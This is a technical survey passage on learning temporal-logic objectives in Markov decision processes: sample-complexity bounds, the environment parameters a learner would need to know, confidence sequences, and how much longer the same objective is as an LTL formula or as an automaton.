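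In the slow-or-fast example, with the two-state averaging machine and q = 0.9, that happens at about round 892 for p = 0.01 and about round 8,992 for p = 0.001. The learner cannot tell which round that is. Even at the best possible rate for discounted reward, round k takes on the order of k⁵ samples for each state and action, so all the rounds up to k take on the order of k⁶. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the total by about a million. Le and colleagues suggest that reusing estimates from earlier rounds would reduce the number of samples needed, but they give no finite-time guarantee.

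### Learning the average directly

The alternative to using a rising sequence of discount factors is to optimize the average reward directly. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) do this in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, for an agent that learns over a single lifetime without being reset to its starting state. They use Differential Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward instead of discounting, and doesn't build a model of the environment.

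The guarantee requires two assumptions. The environment must be *communicating*, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other. The objective must be an *absolute liveness* property, meaning that it is satisfiable and that an acceptable trajectory stays acceptable when any finite sequence is added to its start. F *goal*, F G *up* and G F *check* are absolute liveness properties. G *up* does not qualify, because a single fall at the start violates it. Under these assumptions, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the objective is always 0 or 1, because the agent can reach any region where it could succeed.

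The convergence proof for Differential Q-learning requires the product to be communicating as well, and it may not be. For example, the automaton for "eventually *a* forever, or eventually not-*a* forever" commits to one of the two halves and can never switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton, but not the environment, to its initial state. For absolute liveness objectives, finitely many resets are harmless because everything before the last one is a finite prefix.

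Accepting transitions give a reward of 1, and each reset incurs a penalty, which must be large enough that no policy gains by resetting forever. Suppose the objective is F G *a* ∨ G F *b*, the agent can keep *a* true for at most about 1,000 steps at a time, and it can reach *b* once every 10,000 steps. Visiting *b* repeatedly satisfies the objective and earns 0.0001 per step. A policy that holds *a* for as long as possible, resets and repeats never satisfies the objective, but with a penalty of 100 it earns about 0.9 per step. The penalty must be at least about 1,000 for the first policy to earn more. In general, the threshold in the proof is 1/f, where f is a lower bound on how often a policy that keeps resetting must reset. That frequency depends on the environment, so this scheme too has a parameter that the learner cannot set with certainty in advance.

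The guarantee also covers only policies that choose their action from the current product state. An agent with unlimited memory could hold *a* for one step, leave and reset, then hold it for two steps, then three, and so on. Its resets become so rare that its average reward tends to 1, yet it violates F G *a*. The theorem also guarantees convergence only for a suitable penalty and doesn't bound the number of samples.

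Kazemi and colleagues compared the average-reward method with Q-learning on the rewards of Hahn and of Bozkurt. They sampled 200 combinations of settings for each method and example, and trained each for 10 million steps without resetting the agent to the starting state. On many examples, none of the combinations for the two older methods ever satisfied the objective, while the average-reward method always had some that satisfied it with probability 1. This test favors the new method, since the older ones assume that the agent can start again.

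The difference largely disappears when the older methods are allowed restarts and all settings are tuned by hand. The average-reward method had the shortest training time on three of ten examples and the longest on three others. It took 1.0 seconds on a 16-state example where the others took 9.9 and 20.2, and 16.4 seconds on a 1,296-state example where they took just over 3. The penalty was 1 in eight of the ten examples, 2 in another, and 150 in one with 202 states. Kazemi and colleagues used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. A model checker computes satisfaction probabilities from the transition probabilities, which a learner in an unknown environment does not have.

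## What extra knowledge or weaker promise makes temporal objectives learnable?

No fixed number of samples is enough to learn F *goal* in every environment, because for any number, some environment has an exit too rare to appear reliably in that many samples. One remedy is to give the learner information that limits how rare or slow the decisive events can be. Another is to weaken the guarantee, so that it no longer promises a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of samples in every environment. A prior over environments gives the learner some information and also weakens the guarantee somewhat.

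### A known minimum transition probability

Write p_min for the minimum transition probability, and suppose the learner knows a lower bound on it. The learner can then rule out outcomes that it has never seen. If an outcome is possible, n samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. This falls below δ once

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

For δ = 0.01, this requires 459 samples when p_min = 0.01 and 4,603 when p_min = 0.001. Being right about all states and actions at once adds only a logarithmic term to the number of samples.

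After that many samples of every action, the learner has very probably identified which transitions are possible, so it can tell a safe room from a leaky one. It can also work out which end components of the product are accepting, because that depends only on which transitions exist. It still has to find the policy most likely to reach an accepting end component.

Knowing which transitions are possible would not be enough on its own. Suppose action a₁ moves the agent from the start to the goal with probability 2p and to the trap with probability p, while a₂ reverses these probabilities. In a second environment, the actions swap roles. Both environments have the same possible transitions, and repeating the better action has value ⅔ while repeating the worse one has value ⅓. A learner cannot tell which action is better until the agent leaves the start, which takes on the order of 1/p samples.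 A known p_min helps here too, because it limits this number.

That limit can be enormous, though. Suppose the agent must make ten successful moves in a row, each move succeeds with probability 0.1, and any failure sends it back to the beginning. No transition has a probability below 0.1, but the agent needs about 11 billion steps on average to finish. In general, the longest average wait can grow like 1/p_min raised to the number of states.

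Someone who wrote the simulator can often read p_min off the code. Nobody can do this for a robot in unfamiliar terrain, so the user has to guess. A guess that is too low only wastes samples, but one that is too high is dangerous. Suppose a user sets p_min to 0.001 for a room that actually leaks with probability one in a million. After 4,603 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that the learner has seen no leak. It then declares the room safe, even though staying there forever has value 0.

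### ω-PAC and the recurrence time

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a different quantity, which measures how soon a finite trajectory is enough to determine what it will do forever. Under a fixed stationary policy in the product MDP, every trajectory eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. Which set it enters determines whether the objective holds.

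The ε-recurrence time of a policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a trajectory of length T visits every state of some closed set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all deterministic stationary policies. In the two environments with rare exits, the goal and the trap are each a closed set of one state, so T is roughly the time by which the agent has left the start with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.05, this is about 3/p, or 3,000 steps at p = 0.001 and 3 million at p = 0.000001.

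The proof works only if "twice" means two complete rounds of the closed set, which is more than the definition requires. Suppose the agent starts in state *t*, moves to state *u* with probability 0.01 per step, and returns from *u* with a tiny probability q. Within a few hundred steps, it has usually visited *t* many times and then *u* many times, however small q is. Those steps do not show whether it will ever return to *t*, but "visit *t* infinitely often" has value 1 if q is positive and 0 if q is zero. Requiring two complete rounds fixes the proof because T then grows with 1/q.

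Their algorithm, ω-PAC, takes T as an input, along with ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. It works as follows:

1. Count how often the agent has tried each action in each product state. A state-action pair becomes "known" after k tries.
2. Build a model of the product. Known pairs get their observed frequencies. Unknown pairs lead to an imaginary state where the objective is satisfied.
3. Compute the best stationary policy for this model, follow it in the real environment for T steps from the initial state, and update the counts.
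4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy can visit only known pairs within T steps, then return it.

The imaginary state makes the agent explore because it makes every unknown state-action pair look certain to succeed. The policy therefore directs the agent to each unknown pair until it has k samples of the pair's actual outcomes. R-MAX, a 2003 algorithm for ordinary rewards, uses the same idea.

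The threshold is

k = |S|²T² ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2ε²)

This brings each estimated probability within ε/(|S|T) of the truth, so the errors over |S| possible next states and T steps add up to at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is within 6ε of the best. Perez and colleagues also show that the current policy is more than 9ε below the best for at most on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

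Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires k to be about 71 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee a value within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and no run returned a suboptimal policy. In a second test, on a short chain of states, much smaller values of k usually sufficed. The formula clearly requires more samples than necessary in these two environments, but such small tests don't show how far a user could safely cut k elsewhere.

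A user who could compute T would need the transition probabilities, which are what the learner lacks. Perez and colleagues offer a bound on T in terms of p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|)

The smallest transition probability in their grid is 0.2, and this bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. Since k grows with T², using the bound would multiply the samples per pair by about 10¹⁸.

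Setting T too low can make the algorithm stop before it has learned anything. Suppose a user enters T = 100 for the environments with rare exits, again with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. ω-PAC then tries each action at the start about 86 million times, which is plenty if p is one in a million. If p is one in a billion, there is a 0.84 probability that none of these tries leads to an exit. In that case, the agent can never leave the start in the learned model, so ω-PAC returns an arbitrary action.

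### Seeing a transition once is cheaper than estimating it

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, get much sharper bounds by separating the task of discovering which transitions are possible from that of estimating the probabilities of some of them. The learner's objective is to visit a target region infinitely often, possibly with a constraint on a second region. For example, a robot might service several sites while keeping a minimum probability of returning to its charger infinitely often. LTL objectives reduce to this form in the product of the MDP with a suitable Büchi automaton.

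Their bounds use two properties of the environment. The first is the transient time B, which is the average time before the agent enters the states it will keep revisiting, for the worst choice of starting state and deterministic stationary policy. The second is p, the smallest non-zero transition probability inside a maximal end component (an end component that no larger one contains), considering only actions that are certain to keep the agent inside.

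With a generative model, their algorithm needs on the order of

1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair, up to logarithms. It first records which transitions occur in the samples and finds the maximal end components of the resulting graph. It then shrinks each component to a single state, where the agent can either stay forever or leave by one of the exits. What remains is the problem of reaching a good component, which accounts for the term B/ε². Once the agent is in the chosen component, it picks at random among the actions that keep it there. It then visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, whatever the exact probabilities are.

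1/p appears without a factor of 1/ε² because the learner has to see each internal transition once but never has to estimate its probability. An internal transition with probability one in a million therefore adds about a million samples per pair. With a factor of 1/ε², it would add 10,000 times as many for ε = 0.01.

Wagner and colleagues also prove that both terms are unavoidable. In the example for the first term, an agent has two options. One leads to the target region forever with probability ½ and otherwise to failure. The other leads to a loop that returns to the target with probability β at each step. This second option has value 1 if β is positive, because the agent then returns infinitely often, and value 0 if β is zero. In both cases the agent settles into its final set of states within two steps, so B is at most 2 and does not distinguish them. Telling them apart takes on the order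 of 1/p samples, where p is the known lower bound on positive values of β. For the second term, they adapt an earlier family of average-reward problems to show that reaching an absorbing goal takes on the order of B/ε² samples per pair.

An earlier bound, published by Voloshin and colleagues in 2022, was of order 1/p_min + |S|²B/ε⁴ per pair, so the new bound removes two factors of |S| and two of 1/ε. The new bound is also much smaller than the one for ω-PAC, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the new algorithm must be able to sample any state at will, while ω-PAC needs only resets.

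B and p are no easier to know than T. If the user's B is too low, the learner may miss a rare exit and accept a component that the agent will eventually leave. If the user's bound on p is too high, the learner may miss a rare way back to the target and reject a component that would have satisfied the objective.

### Counting only the time that success takes

Both T and B depend on the slowest policy in the environment, even if no sensible agent would follow it. In 2024, Svoboda and colleagues introduced a less strict measure for reachability, the expected conditional distance (ECD). In an MDP, the ECD is the average number of steps to the goal under the fastest optimal policy, counting only the trajectories that reach the goal.

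A bound L on the ECD lets the learner impose a deadline. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of the successful trajectories take more than L/ε steps, so a deadline of L/ε lowers the chance of success by at most ε. "Reach the goal by the deadline" is finitary and therefore learnable.

The measures can differ enormously even for F *goal* in simple environments:

| Environment | p_min | T for ε = 0.05 | B | ECD |
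|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits from the start with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | about 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten moves in a row, each with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | about 33 billion | about 11 billion | about 11 billion |
| Goal one step away, but another action enters a swamp that leads to a dead end after a million steps on average | 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 1 million | 1 |

In the last environment, an agent that heads straight for the goal never meets the swamp, and only the ECD reflects this.

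*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the ECD to two-player games. Max tries to reach a target, and Min tries to prevent it. The current state determines which player moves.

The obvious extensions give deadlines that are far too short. In one example, Max can take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 0.9, or pass the move to Min. Min can take a gamble that reaches it with probability 0.8, or wait, which reaches it with probability 0.001 at each step. Without a deadline, waiting is a mistake for Min, because the play eventually reaches the target with probability 1. With a deadline of 100 steps, waiting is better for Min than gambling, because the chance of reaching the target in time is below 0.1. The deadline must therefore be much longer than 100 steps, but five natural definitions of the ECD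 give 1 or 2 here, because they let a player end the game at once.

Asadi and colleagues instead find how long the fastest of Max's best replies takes against each of Min's strategies, and then take the largest of these times. If Min waits, Max's best reply is to pass the move, and the play takes 1,001 steps on average. As defined, the largest time can be infinite, although they state that it is finite in every game. Min may be able to stay next to the target for any number of steps and then move onto it. The guarantee doesn't cover games that allow this.

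In games with an ECD of at most L, both players can learn near-optimal strategies from on the order of |S|³|A|L⁷/ε¹⁰ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each player sees only its own states and runs its own algorithm, but the two must cooperate while learning, since an uncooperative Min could keep ending the game early and prevent Max from exploring. Asadi and colleagues add a step counter to each state and work backwards from the deadline, finding a good action for one state and step at a time, without estimating transition probabilities. The bound is polynomial, but with L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the factor L⁷/ε¹⁰ alone is 10²⁴.

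A user is more likely to know the ECD roughly than any of the other quantities. A warehouse manager may be confident that any worthwhile route takes less than ten minutes, without knowing any transition probability. If L is too low, the learner optimises for a deadline that is too early. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the deadline that Asadi and colleagues use, 2(L + 1)/ε, is 220 steps. An action that succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt has only about a 20% chance of succeeding by then, although it always works eventually if repeated. The learner will therefore prefer a gamble that fails half the time. That policy is at least a good one for 220 steps, unlike a policy that stays in a leaky room because it looked safe.

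### Guessing the missing number again and again

A learner that doesn't know p_min can guess it and keep lowering the guess. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm for finite environments with resets. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, and aims for an error and a failure probability of 2⁻ᵏ as well.

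In each stage, the algorithm simulates many runs and adds them to a model of the environment. It then collapses the model's end components and computes lower and upper bounds on the chance of reaching the goal from each state. Without the collapse, the upper bounds might never fall. For example, if two non-goal states lead only to each other, both upper bounds start at 1 and stay there, because each update copies the other state's bound. The algorithm uses the final bounds to choose the policy for the stage.

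From some stage onwards, the guess is below the true p_min and the stage's PAC guarantee holds. The rest of the proof resembles Le and colleagues' proof for average reward. The errors and failure probabilities shrink from stage to stage, so with probability 1 every policy is optimal from some stage onwards. Le and colleagues' result also ends in exactly optimal policies, although Palasamudram and colleagues present theirs as stronger.

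The user does not need to know the transition probabilities, but there is no way to tell when the learner has finished. The numbers of runs required by the proof are also too large to be useful in practice. For stage k, the proof uses (μ2⁻ᵏ/|A|)^|S| as a lower bound on the chance that one run shows the least likely transition, where μ is the probability of exploring at random at each step, |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With ten states, four actions and μ = 0.1, the proof requires more than 10⁴⁶ runs in stage 10, the first stage that covers a minimum transition probability of p_min = 0.001.

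With some practical adjustments, the algorithm did far better in tests on nine standard benchmarks. The policies typically stopped improving at stage 2, when the algorithm still assumed that every transition has a probability of at least one in four. On one benchmark, a model of philosophers sharing forks, the bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16, so someone running the algorithm would have had an optimal policy for about 14 stages without being able to tell. Success on the Zeroconf benchmark means little, because the highest possible chance of reaching the goal there is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal.

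Wagner and colleagues give their algorithm a similar wrapper. After N samples per pair, it sets B to N^¼ and ε to N^−¼. It also converges with probability 1. If the true B is 1,000, the guess is too small until N reaches 10¹².

### Intervals that report how much the learner knows

Statistical model checking decides when to stop sampling as it runs, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. The program simulates the environment, forms confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, and computes and reports a lower and an upper bound on the best value. It stops when the bounds are close enough together, so easy environments need fewer samples than hard ones, and the user can see the difference.

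*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the program knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The paper points out that without this knowledge, if a coin has only ever come up tails, the interval for the probability of eventually seeing heads runs from 0 to 1, which is correct but uninformative, and no number of further tails will shrink it. A known p_min lets the program conclude after enough tails that heads are impossible.

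If the user's list of possible transitions omits a real one, the program may report a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

The intervals can also be wrong for a statistical reason. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a sample size chosen in advance. Many programs instead recompute the interval as they collect data and stop when it is narrow enough, which gives it more chances to be wrong. By the law of the iterated logarithm, if sampling continues forever, the usual intervals around a running average will, with probability 1, exclude the true mean infinitely often.

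Kueffner and colleagues conclude that most earlier correctness proofs in this field are invalid, including the one for ω-PAC. But as published, ω-PAC estimates each pair only once, after a number of samples fixed in advance, so it is not obvious that their objection applies to it.

Their remedy is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. One construction tests every candidate value q for a transition probability. Before each sample, the program estimates the probability from the samples so far. It then multiplies a running score for q by the estimated probability of the observed outcome, divided by that outcome's probability under q. If q is the true value, the expected score stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The interval at any time contains the candidates whose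 score is at most 1/δ.

The best confidence sequences are only slightly wider than ordinary confidence intervals. After t samples, an ordinary interval shrinks like √(ln(1/δ)/t), and the best confidence sequences shrink like √((ln ln t + ln(1/δ))/t). At a million samples, ln ln t is about 2.6.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on benchmark models, scoring each by how many times as many samples it needed as the best method for that model. Their best method, which tests the whole distribution over next states at once, scored 1.3. A corrected version of a 2019 program scored 50. The same general approach scored 5.9 with a better schedule and better intervals, so much of the difference comes from those two choices.

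### Approximating the objective

Another weaker promise is to learn an approximation of the objective, still without knowing the environment. Yang's thesis calls this "limit PAC-learnability". A sequence of computable, PAC-learnable objectives approximates an objective that no program can compute, and the learner learns one objective from the sequence. For F *goal*, the sequence could be "reach the goal within H steps" with increasing H.

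Some objectives need more than one limit. F G *up* is true if the pendulum stays up from some step m onward. A finite test can only check that it is up from step m to step n, so n has to go to infinity first, and then m. Yang represents uncomputable objectives by nested limits like these and gives sufficient conditions for limit PAC-learnability.

Conditions are necessary because an approximation can converge to the true objective on every trajectory while its optimal policies remain bad for that objective. The approximation works for F *goal* because reaching the goal within H steps implies reaching it eventually. A policy's true value is therefore at least its value for the deadline, and for large enough H a near-optimal policy for the deadline is near-optimal for F *goal*. But "stay safe for H steps" does not imply "stay safe forever". For every H, a policy that stays in the safe room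 for exactly H steps and then walks into the trap is optimal for the approximation but has value 0 for the real objective. Restricting the learner to deterministic stationary policies in the product prevents this, because there are only finitely many of them and a large enough H brings all their approximate values close to the true ones.

The user still has to choose H, and the right choice depends on the transition probabilities, just as the right discount factor does. If H is too small, the policy will be right for a deadline that is too short. That may be acceptable to someone who knows how long the agent will operate, since the deadline is then part of what they want.

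### A prior over environments

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over environments, called a prior, and updates it with each observation. It aims for the best average performance over environments drawn from the prior, which is a weaker promise than good performance in every environment.

The number of samples needed depends on the prior. If the two environments with rare exits are equally likely, a learner that has seen no exit has to guess, so its failure probability is half the chance of seeing none. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, that chance is 1/(N + 1) after N samples, so 4 samples bring the average failure probability down to 0.1. If the logarithm of p is uniform instead, with p between one in a billion and 1, reaching the same average takes about 9 million samples. Either prior might seem a reasonable choice when nobody knows p. But if p is actually one in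 a million, a learner that stops after the 4 samples suggested by the first prior will almost certainly have seen no exit and will have to guess.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) turns this approach into an algorithm for LTL. The algorithm's state combines the environment's state, the learner's current belief about the transition probabilities, and the state of an automaton for the formula. An action can then be worth taking because it brings the task closer to completion or because it improves the belief.

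There are too many of these combined states to solve the problem exactly, so the algorithm searches a tree of possible futures from the current one. It samples an environment from the belief, simulates actions in it while updating the belief and the automaton, and passes the rewards back up the tree. If the automaton reaches a state from which it can never accept, the search stops there and returns 0. Hau and Abate report that the method satisfies its objectives more often, and with fewer samples, than methods that don't learn a model.

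In environments with finitely many states, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to keeping a count for every possible next state. If every count starts above zero, the learner is certain that every transition is possible, even one that never appears in any number of samples. Under that belief, every room leaks, so every policy has value 0 for G ¬*trap* and value 1 for F *goal*. The undiscounted objective then gives the learner no reason to prefer one policy to another. Hau and Abate use a discount factor and a limited search depth, which do separate the policies, but by how soon the planner expects to reach the trap or the goal. For the learner to consider a perfectly safe room possible, the user has to include that possibility in the prior.

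## How much longer is the same objective in one notation than in another?

An objective requires the same number of samples in any notation, but its description can be much longer in one notation than in another. For some LTLf formulas with fewer than 100 symbols, the smallest equivalent deterministic automaton has more than four billion states.

### What a claim about size means

One notation is exponentially more succinct than another if some objectives have short descriptions in the first but need exponentially longer ones in the second. The size of an automaton is usually its number of states. For formulas, Boker and colleagues distinguish length, which counts every node of the syntax tree, from size, which counts a repeated subformula only once.

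To prove an upper bound on growth, it is enough to give a translation whose output never exceeds the bound. A lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible translation, so showing that one translation produces long output is not enough. The proof needs a family of objectives, one for each number n, whose descriptions grow slowly with n in the first notation, and it must show that even the shortest equivalent descriptions in the second grow fast.

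*Interval vs. Point Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2017) proves that LTL formulas can be exponentially longer than equivalent formulas in a logic that describes intervals of time instead of single moments. The two logics are equally expressive, and every LTL formula has an equivalent interval formula of proportional length. The proof of the exponential gap uses a known limit of LTL. If any sequence satisfies an LTL formula of length m, then so does one that consists of at most 2ᵐ steps followed by a loop of at most m2ᵐ steps. The paper constructs short interval formulas that only much longer computations satisfy, so an equivalent LTL formula needs an exponentially larger m.

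Lower bounds for automata rely on a different limit. An automaton's only memory is its current state, so it needs at least as many states as there are histories it must distinguish.

### Remembering the last n steps

Consider finite sequences in which the label *a* holds at some steps and not at others. The condition is that *a* held n steps from the end, counting the last step as the first from the end. In LTLf, this is

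F(*a* ∧ X…X ¬X true)

with n − 1 copies of X before ¬X true. The formula works because X has a slightly different meaning in LTLf than in LTL. As Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, point out, Xφ requires that there be a next step, so ¬X true holds only at the last one. The whole formula has n + 5 symbols.

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same labels, and it accepts a sequence if at least one of its runs ends in an accepting state. It needs only n + 1 states for this condition. The automaton stays in its first state until it guesses that an *a* is the nth label from the end, then counts the remaining n − 1 steps. The guess is correct if the sequence ends exactly when the count does.

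A deterministic automaton has only one run, so it cannot guess. Suppose that two histories of n steps differ at step i, where *a* held in one but not in the other. If the same i − 1 steps follow both, step i is then n steps from the end, so the automaton must accept one sequence and reject the other. It can do this only if the two histories led to different states. There are 2ⁿ possible histories, so the automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states. That many is enough, because the automaton only has to track whether *a* held at each of the last n steps.

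At n = 20, the formula has 25 symbols, the nondeterministic automaton has 21 states and the deterministic one has 1,048,576.

The same argument works for infinite trajectories. Take the objective "whenever *check* holds, *a* held n steps earlier", and two histories of n steps without a *check* that differ in whether *a* held at step i. A single *check* after i − 1 more steps violates the objective after one history but not the other. A deterministic automaton must therefore reach different states after the two histories, whatever its acceptance condition, so it needs at least 2ⁿ states.

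Planning normally uses a deterministic or nearly deterministic automaton, because an agent can then follow the automaton's state by reading labels. In the first example, an agent would need to know when the sequence will end in order to guess correctly.

### Remembering which words have appeared

For a larger gap, let the sequence consist of n-bit words, with one bit per step. The label *b* holds when the bit is 1, and *start* marks the first bit of each word. The condition is that the final word appeared earlier. A robot at a door might face this task when deciding whether it has seen the latest badge number before.

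A deterministic automaton has to remember exactly which words have appeared. If two histories contain different sets of words, some word is in one set but not in the other. If that word comes next and the sequence then ends, the automaton must accept after one history and reject after the other. It therefore needs a separate state for every set of words. There are 2ⁿ words and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of words:

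| n | Possible words | States needed by a deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

An LTLf formula for the same condition is

F( *start* ∧ XF *start* ∧ C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ₋₁ )

where Cⱼ stands for Xʲ*b* ↔ F(*start* ∧ ¬XF *start* ∧ Xʲ*b*), and Xʲ for j copies of X. The outer F picks out an earlier word. The part *start* ∧ ¬XF *start* is true only at the beginning of the final word, since no other word starts after it. Each Cⱼ then requires the two words to agree on one bit.

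At n = 5 this formula has 86 symbols, counting ↔ as one. Its length grows like n², because Xʲ*b* has j + 1 symbols. But X³*b* contains X²*b*, which contains X*b*, so the number of distinct subformulas grows only in proportion to n. Measured by distinct subformulas, the gap in size between the formula and the deterministic automaton is fully double-exponential.

A nondeterministic automaton needs on the order of 2ⁿ states. That many are enough because it can guess which earlier word will match the final one, store that word's n bits and compare them with the final word. At least 2ⁿ are necessary because the automaton must accept "w, w" for each of the 2ⁿ words w, and its accepting runs for different words must be in different states after the first word. If the runs for two different words w and v were in the same state at that point, the automaton could start with the run for w and continue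 with the run for v, so it would wrongly accept "w, v".

For infinite trajectories, the label *query* replaces *start* as the marker for the beginning of the word to look up. The objective "the queried word appeared earlier" has an equally short LTL formula, and any deterministic automaton for it still needs 2^(2ⁿ) states.

### What each translation costs

General translations explain why these two examples are about as bad as things get. Suppose an LTL formula has m distinct subformulas.

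An alternating automaton can split into several copies that must all accept. It needs about one state per subformula. To check φ ∧ ψ, it sends one copy to check φ and another to check ψ. To check φUψ, it either checks ψ now or checks φ now and φUψ at the next step.

A nondeterministic automaton has to do all this in a single run. It guesses at every step which of the m subformulas are true, and there are 2ᵐ possible guesses. A deterministic automaton must keep track of every guess that could still turn out to be right, which means remembering a set of guesses, and there are 2^(2ᵐ) such sets. (On infinite sequences, it has to remember somewhat more than the set, but the growth is still double-exponential.)

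An automaton for a PPLTL formula needs no guesses, because the formula refers only to steps that have already happened. Yφ is true now if φ was true at the previous step. φSψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φSψ was true at the previous step. The automaton can store the truth value of each subformula and update all of them whenever it reads new labels. It needs at most 2ᵐ states plus a starting state. Exponential growth can still occur, because the PPLTL formula for "*a* held n steps from the end" is just *a* with n − 1 copies of Y in front.

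| From | To | Growth in the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Alternating automaton | Linear | Boker and colleagues |
| LTL | Nondeterministic automaton | Exponential | Boker and colleagues |
| LTL | Deterministic automaton | Double-exponential | Boker and colleagues |
| LTLf | Nondeterministic finite automaton | Exponential | Aminof and colleagues |
| LTLf | Deterministic finite automaton | Double-exponential | Aminof and colleagues |
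| PPLTL | Deterministic finite automaton | Exponential | Aminof and colleagues |
| ∀Φ, with Φ in LTLf | Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | Double-exponential | Bansal and colleagues |

The last row concerns the LTLf+ formula ∀Φ, which means that every prefix satisfies Φ. Bansal and colleagues prove that growth here is double-exponential even with nondeterminism, although nondeterminism prevents such growth for Φ alone. Their lower bound is 2^(2^(c√m)) for a formula of size m and some constant c.

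The words example shows why guessing no longer helps. Let Φ be "if the sequence ends with a complete queried word, that word appeared earlier", so ∀Φ requires every queried word to have appeared earlier. After reading a list of all the words in a set A, the automaton must accept if the rest of the sequence queries every word in A. If it could be in the same state after the list for a different set B, it would also accept A's list followed by B's queries, and B's list followed by A's queries. One set contains a word that the other lacks, so at least one of these sequences violates the objective. The automaton therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) sets.

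LTLf+ can therefore be exponentially more succinct than LTL. An LTL formula of size m has a nondeterministic automaton of size at most exponential in m, so any LTL formula for this objective must have size of order 2ⁿ or more.

### From automata back to formulas

An automaton has an equivalent LTL formula only if some counter-free deterministic automaton accepts the same sequences. Boker and colleagues prove that every counter-free deterministic automaton with n states has an equivalent LTL formula of at most triple-exponential length, 2^(2^(2^(cn))) for some constant c. They know of no earlier elementary bound, meaning one no higher than a tower of exponentials of fixed height.

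The main difficulty is that an automaton summarises the past in its state, whereas an LTL formula has no state and refers only to the future. Boker and colleagues first replace the automaton with a cascade, a chain of simpler automata where each reads the labels as well as the current states of the automata before it. Each input to a component either leaves its state unchanged or resets it to a state determined by that input alone. An automaton with n states may need up to 2ⁿ components.

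They then construct formulas for statements of the form "the cascade gets from configuration S to configuration T without passing through B". The formula for i components contains formulas for i − 1 components, which themselves contain other formulas for i − 1 components. Each extra component therefore roughly squares the length, so the length is double-exponential in the number of components. There may be 2ⁿ components, so the length can be triple-exponential in n.

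Even for an automaton with three states and two possible inputs, the bound on the length of just one of the formulas for getting from S to T has about 164,000 digits.

Nobody knows whether the triple-exponential bound is tight. Boker and colleagues say there is "no known non-linear lower bound", so every counter-free deterministic automaton might have an LTL formula whose length is proportional to the automaton's size. For finite sequences, an older translation by Wilke grows only double-exponentially. The newer translation has the advantage of preserving the class of the objective. For example, it turns an automaton for a safety objective into a formula whose syntax alone shows that it expresses a safety objective.

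Boker and colleagues do have tight bounds for finite sequences in which every step has the same labels, so that only the length of the sequence matters. By the fact about repeated blocks that showed why LTL cannot express "*p* at every even step", a formula of nesting depth d cannot distinguish between any two lengths above d. This makes exact counting expensive:

- An alternating automaton with 2n states can accept only sequences of length 2ⁿ⁻¹. It has two states for each digit of a binary counter, and different copies check different digits. An equivalent formula must have depth at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the gap is exponential.
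- A nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept exactly the lengths that are sums of 10s and 11s. It goes round a loop of 11 steps with a shortcut that skips one of them. The largest length that is not such a sum is 89, so an equivalent formula must have depth at least 89. With k and k + 1 in place of 10 and 11, that length is k² − k − 1, and the gap is quadratic.
- Deterministic automata are at most a constant factor smaller than the shortest formulas.

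### Looking forwards and looking backwards

LTLf and PPLTL can each be exponentially shorter than the other. Both directions follow from the condition that the final word appeared earlier.

The LTLf formula for this condition has size proportional to n. A PPLTL formula with m distinct subformulas has a deterministic automaton with at most 2ᵐ + 1 states. An automaton for this condition needs 2^(2ⁿ) states, so m must be at least 2ⁿ. At n = 20, any PPLTL formula for the condition has over a million distinct subformulas.

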